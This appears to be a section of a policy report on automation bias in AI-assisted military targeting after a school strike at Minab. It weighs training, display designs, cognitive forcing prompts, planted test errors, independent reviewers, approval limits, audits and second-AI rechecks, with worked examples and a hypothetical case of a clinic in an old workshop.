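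In *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, Trumbull (2026) argues that the law of armed conflict is poorly suited to giving the public quick clarity after civilians die. The reasonable-commander standard makes that almost unavoidable, because outsiders cannot tell from photographs of a ruined school what the commander knew. In *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) were still assessing the strike's legality in November without the Pentagon's findings.

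## What reduces over-trust, and at what cost?

Researchers have proposed many ways to make people check a machine's recommendation, but almost all the tests used students, online volunteers or medical staff instead of targeting staff. Results were mixed even among these groups. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on human–AI decisions, lists second opinions and prompts that force people to think among the measures that helped. Several other measures had no effect or made reliance worse.

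In their framework for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn and colleagues sort the causes of automation bias into three groups: the user's knowledge and confidence, the system's design, and the organisation's rules. Remedies divide the same way, and one aimed at the wrong group achieves little. For example, an analyst with 30 seconds per target has no time to use a better display.

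### Training the person

Training on known failures shows staff where the software goes wrong before they rely on it, for example on camouflaged vehicles or old records. It mainly prevents the kinds of errors the course covers. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users, and requalification where the technology requires it, but give no figures for how much either reduces errors. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, but they had not been randomly assigned to their training.

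Warnings are a poor substitute for training. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars because drivers were misusing its automatic steering. It issued a software update that made alerts more prominent and could suspend the feature for inattentive drivers. Drivers got no training, only written notes they could skip. In April 2024 regulators opened a new investigation that covered the update.

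Targeting staff may benefit most from a short list of checks the software does not make. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that people may check less if they believe the system "already cross-checks everything", and some Central Command staff reportedly believed something similar before the Minab strike. The list needs frequent revision. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the software since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

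A one-day course for all 100,000 Maven users would take about 450 person-years of work. Training only those who nominate, review or approve targets would take far less time.

### Changing what the user sees

One way to reduce over-trust is to have the analyst examine the image and record an answer before the software shows its label. This prevents the label from shaping the first judgment and gives the command a count of how often people and software disagree. It can also reveal omission errors, because the analyst may mark a launcher that the software missed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews research in which such measures reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least in one-off decisions.

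Having analysts judge a target before they see the software's answer does not prevent over-trust on its own. Participants in the simulated drone mission answered first, and most still deferred to the robot when it disagreed. Judging first also uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save. A command could require this step on a random tenth of targets and still learn how often its analysts disagree with the software.

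Research that Jovchevski and colleagues cite found more automation bias when users weren't shown how confident the system was in each case. But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call such confidence scores "often dubious" because image classifiers can be wrong with high confidence. A score also applies only to the image, which may be out of date. Software can correctly identify a workshop in an old photograph with 97 percent confidence when the building is now a clinic.

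*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three displays on 400 people who had help from a language model. On logic questions, a permanent disclaimer reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Highlighting uncertain words in the model's advice tended to make people rely on it less, whether it was right or wrong. When people estimated quantities from images, none of the displays clearly improved their overall ability to tell good advice from bad. Some participants became more confident after a poor decision, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026).

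Nobody seems to have published a test of whether showing a record's age in a targeting tool reduces over-trust. Showing the age is still attractive because a date takes a second to read and does not depend on a model's estimate of its own accuracy.

Explanations can reduce over-trust, but they can also increase it. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes another experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Citing sources was associated with less over-reliance.

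The experiment on Israeli military personnel fits this pattern, since explanations made them less averse to the AI's recommendations. This helps only if the recommendations are good. A paragraph explaining why a building looks like a workshop may persuade an analyst without helping them check the claim, while a link to a dated photograph makes checking easier.

**Prompts.** A cognitive forcing prompt interrupts quick acceptance of a recommendation, for instance by asking why it might be wrong. Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. In the experiment reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), forcing measures reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations did, but users liked them less, and they mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. In a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, none of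 three forcing measures worked, and results were worst among those who enjoy such thinking least. Too much interruption adds to mental workload and can lower performance, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

Jovchevski and colleagues discuss two more elaborate designs. A reflection machine prompts the user with questions, such as what else the building could be or what the system may have overlooked, and leaves the user to answer them. A defeater is a signal that gives a specific reason to doubt a recommendation. An *undercutting* defeater casts doubt on the evidence ("this image is ten years old"), while a *rebutting* defeater supports a different conclusion ("a local directory lists a clinic here"). Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters for countering automation bias because they show the user the contrary evidence.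 But a rebutting defeater needs a second source, whereas an undercutting one may need only the date of the original evidence.

Both designs take time, and users may ignore a screen full of doubts or answer the questions by rote. A system also encourages acceptance if analysts must write a paragraph to reject a target but can accept one with a click. Requiring one sentence for either choice removes that incentive, but if each sentence takes 30 seconds, 1,000 targets require about eight more hours of work.

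### Changing how the headquarters works

Supervisors can plant false targets in the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security does this with software that adds fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. The mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?* also used planted errors, but to study doctors rather than to protect patients.

If a headquarters plants 50 errors and its staff catch 35, their catch rate is 70 percent, give or take about 13 percentage points. The errors should include outdated records as well as wrong labels, because staff may be good at spotting one and poor at the other. Planting errors takes up reviewers' time and creates a serious new risk that a false target will reach a real unit. The software would have to make it impossible to turn a planted error into an order.

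**Reviewers with separate sources.** A second reviewer who reads the same target folder will probably miss the same outdated record. At Minab, staff reviewed the building several times and nobody updated the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A reviewer who starts from this month's images or a local directory can catch the error. Vetting by other intelligence agencies might provide such a review. It is optional, though one former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip it for the first day of a campaign. It is not publicly known whether Central Command asked for it. Separate review takes analysts' time, and some reviewers will need wider access to secret material.

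**Limits on approvals per hour.** Klare reports that many analysts expect more errors as review time shrinks, but there seems to be no published trial of a limit. At 30 approvals an hour, one officer would need 33 hours to review 1,000 targets, and five officers would need less than seven. A limit may therefore require extra staff more than extra time. It stops a commander from using all the time saved to approve more targets, but it can't ensure that officers spend the two minutes available for each target examining the right evidence.

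**Logs and audits.** A log cannot stop the first bad strike, but people may check more carefully if they expect someone to review their work. In an experiment by Skitka and colleagues, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, participants who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer commission and omission errors than those who answered only for a separate tracking task or for nothing. Auditors should therefore grade whether targets were correct, because grading the number processed could draw attention away from checking, as the tracking task did. Other research casts doubt on the benefits of accountability. Audits also take a lot of work, because somebody has to find out afterwards what each building was.

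### Can a second AI check the first?

After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. The Yeshiva World reports that the functions also help analysts judge whether a building is used by the military or by civilians. Central Command also brought in more open-source intelligence and strengthened its reviews of planned targets before strikes.

Software is well suited to this job because it can compare thousands of records with recent images and public maps without fatigue. But a second AI adds little if it reads only the same old entry as the first. The Decoder reports that the main US target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and that its replacement is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Maven cannot correct the official databases, so an error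 it catches may return in a later list unless a person fixes the record.

The other danger is that reviewers check less carefully when they have the tool. Suppose 50 of 1,000 targets have outdated records, and reviewers working without the tool catch 40 percent of those 50. The table shows how many would go undetected, assuming that the tool and the reviewers make independent errors and that staff resolve every warning correctly.

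| Recheck tool | Reviewers keep checking as before | Reviewers stop checking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 50 |
| Catches 30% | 21 | 35 |
| Catches 80% | 6 | 10 |

If a tool leads reviewers to stop checking, a weak one is worse than no tool (35 errors against 30), but a strong one is still worth having. Without a published catch rate for the new functions, outsiders cannot tell which case applies. An enemy could also label a barracks as a school on a public map, so a mismatch should send the target to a person with other sources rather than clear or remove it automatically.

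### When warnings and delays do harm

Warnings can also make people reject good advice. If the 80 percent tool also wrongly flags one in ten of the 950 sound records, it will issue 135 warnings, 95 of them false. Staff may start dismissing the warnings or throw out good targets to be safe. Planted errors carry a similar risk, because seeing an AI make mistakes can set off algorithm aversion, according to *Advice from artificial intelligence*. Supervisors can reduce this risk by telling staff afterwards which errors were planted and how accurate the software was on real targets.

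A stronger objection from commanders is that slower review gets people killed. Suppose watching a launcher for two more minutes would lower the chance of killing 20 civilians by four percentage points, but raise the chance that the launcher fires a salvo that kills ten people by 10 percentage points. On average the delay would save 0.8 lives and lose one, so with these invented numbers the commander should not wait. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that reflection machines do not suit decisions that people must make within seconds. When decisions are that urgent, staff can do much of the checking in advance, by mapping nearby schools and agreeing on what a crew must see before it fires.

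The objection is much weaker for a fixed building on a planned list, because staff can check the building in the weeks before a strike. Delay does have a drawback if the building is a working command post, so a commander should be able to overrule a warning and record why. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* accepts that AI can speed up the work, but warns that analysts must still know when to question it.

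### A clinic in an old workshop

Suppose a target database lists a building in a port town as an enemy brigade's vehicle workshop. The only image in the target folder is ten years old. The brigade left four years ago, and the town turned the building into a clinic with a new entrance and an ambulance bay. A public map shows the clinic. Maven recommends striking the site in three days, and nobody on the staff has seen a newer image.

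| Measure | Would it catch the error? | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known failures | Probably, if it covered old records | No controlled trial in targeting |
| Judging before seeing the label | No, if the analyst sees only the old image | Outside the military; the aircraft and drone experiments had no comparison group |
| Confidence score | No, and a high score would reassure | Outside the military |
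| Date of the image | Probably, if someone acts on it | No published trial |
| Explanation based on the old record | No | Mostly outside; the Israeli test measured aversion |
| Prompt to look for disqualifying facts | Perhaps, if the analyst searches elsewhere | Outside the military |
| Undercutting defeater | Probably | No published trial in targeting |
| Rebutting defeater | Yes, if it draws on the public map | No published trial in targeting |
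| Planted errors | Only indirectly, by revealing beforehand that staff miss old records | Outside the military |
| Reviewer with separate sources | Very probably | Second opinions, outside the military |
| Limit on approvals | Only if staff use the time to find new evidence | No published trial |
| Logs and audit | Not before the strike, unless they make staff more careful | Accountability, outside the military |
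| Second AI with only the old record | Only if it checks dates | No public results |
| Second AI with new images and maps | Probably | No published catch rate |

The measures that would reveal that the building is a clinic either show that the evidence is old or bring in newer evidence. Asking the analyst to think harder about the ten-year-old photograph would not help, because it does show a workshop. AI may also have helped less with this kind of target than with others. In March 2026 Albergotti reported that the Pentagon's AI was mostly designed to identify unknown or moving targets.

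A headquarters could combine the quickest measures by having the software hold back any fixed target until someone has opened a recent image and searched a public map. If that takes ten minutes, it uses very little of the three days before the strike. These checks would still fail if the new image were too coarse to show the ambulance bay and the map had no entry for the clinic. In that case, watching the building for a day would offer the best chance of finding the patients.
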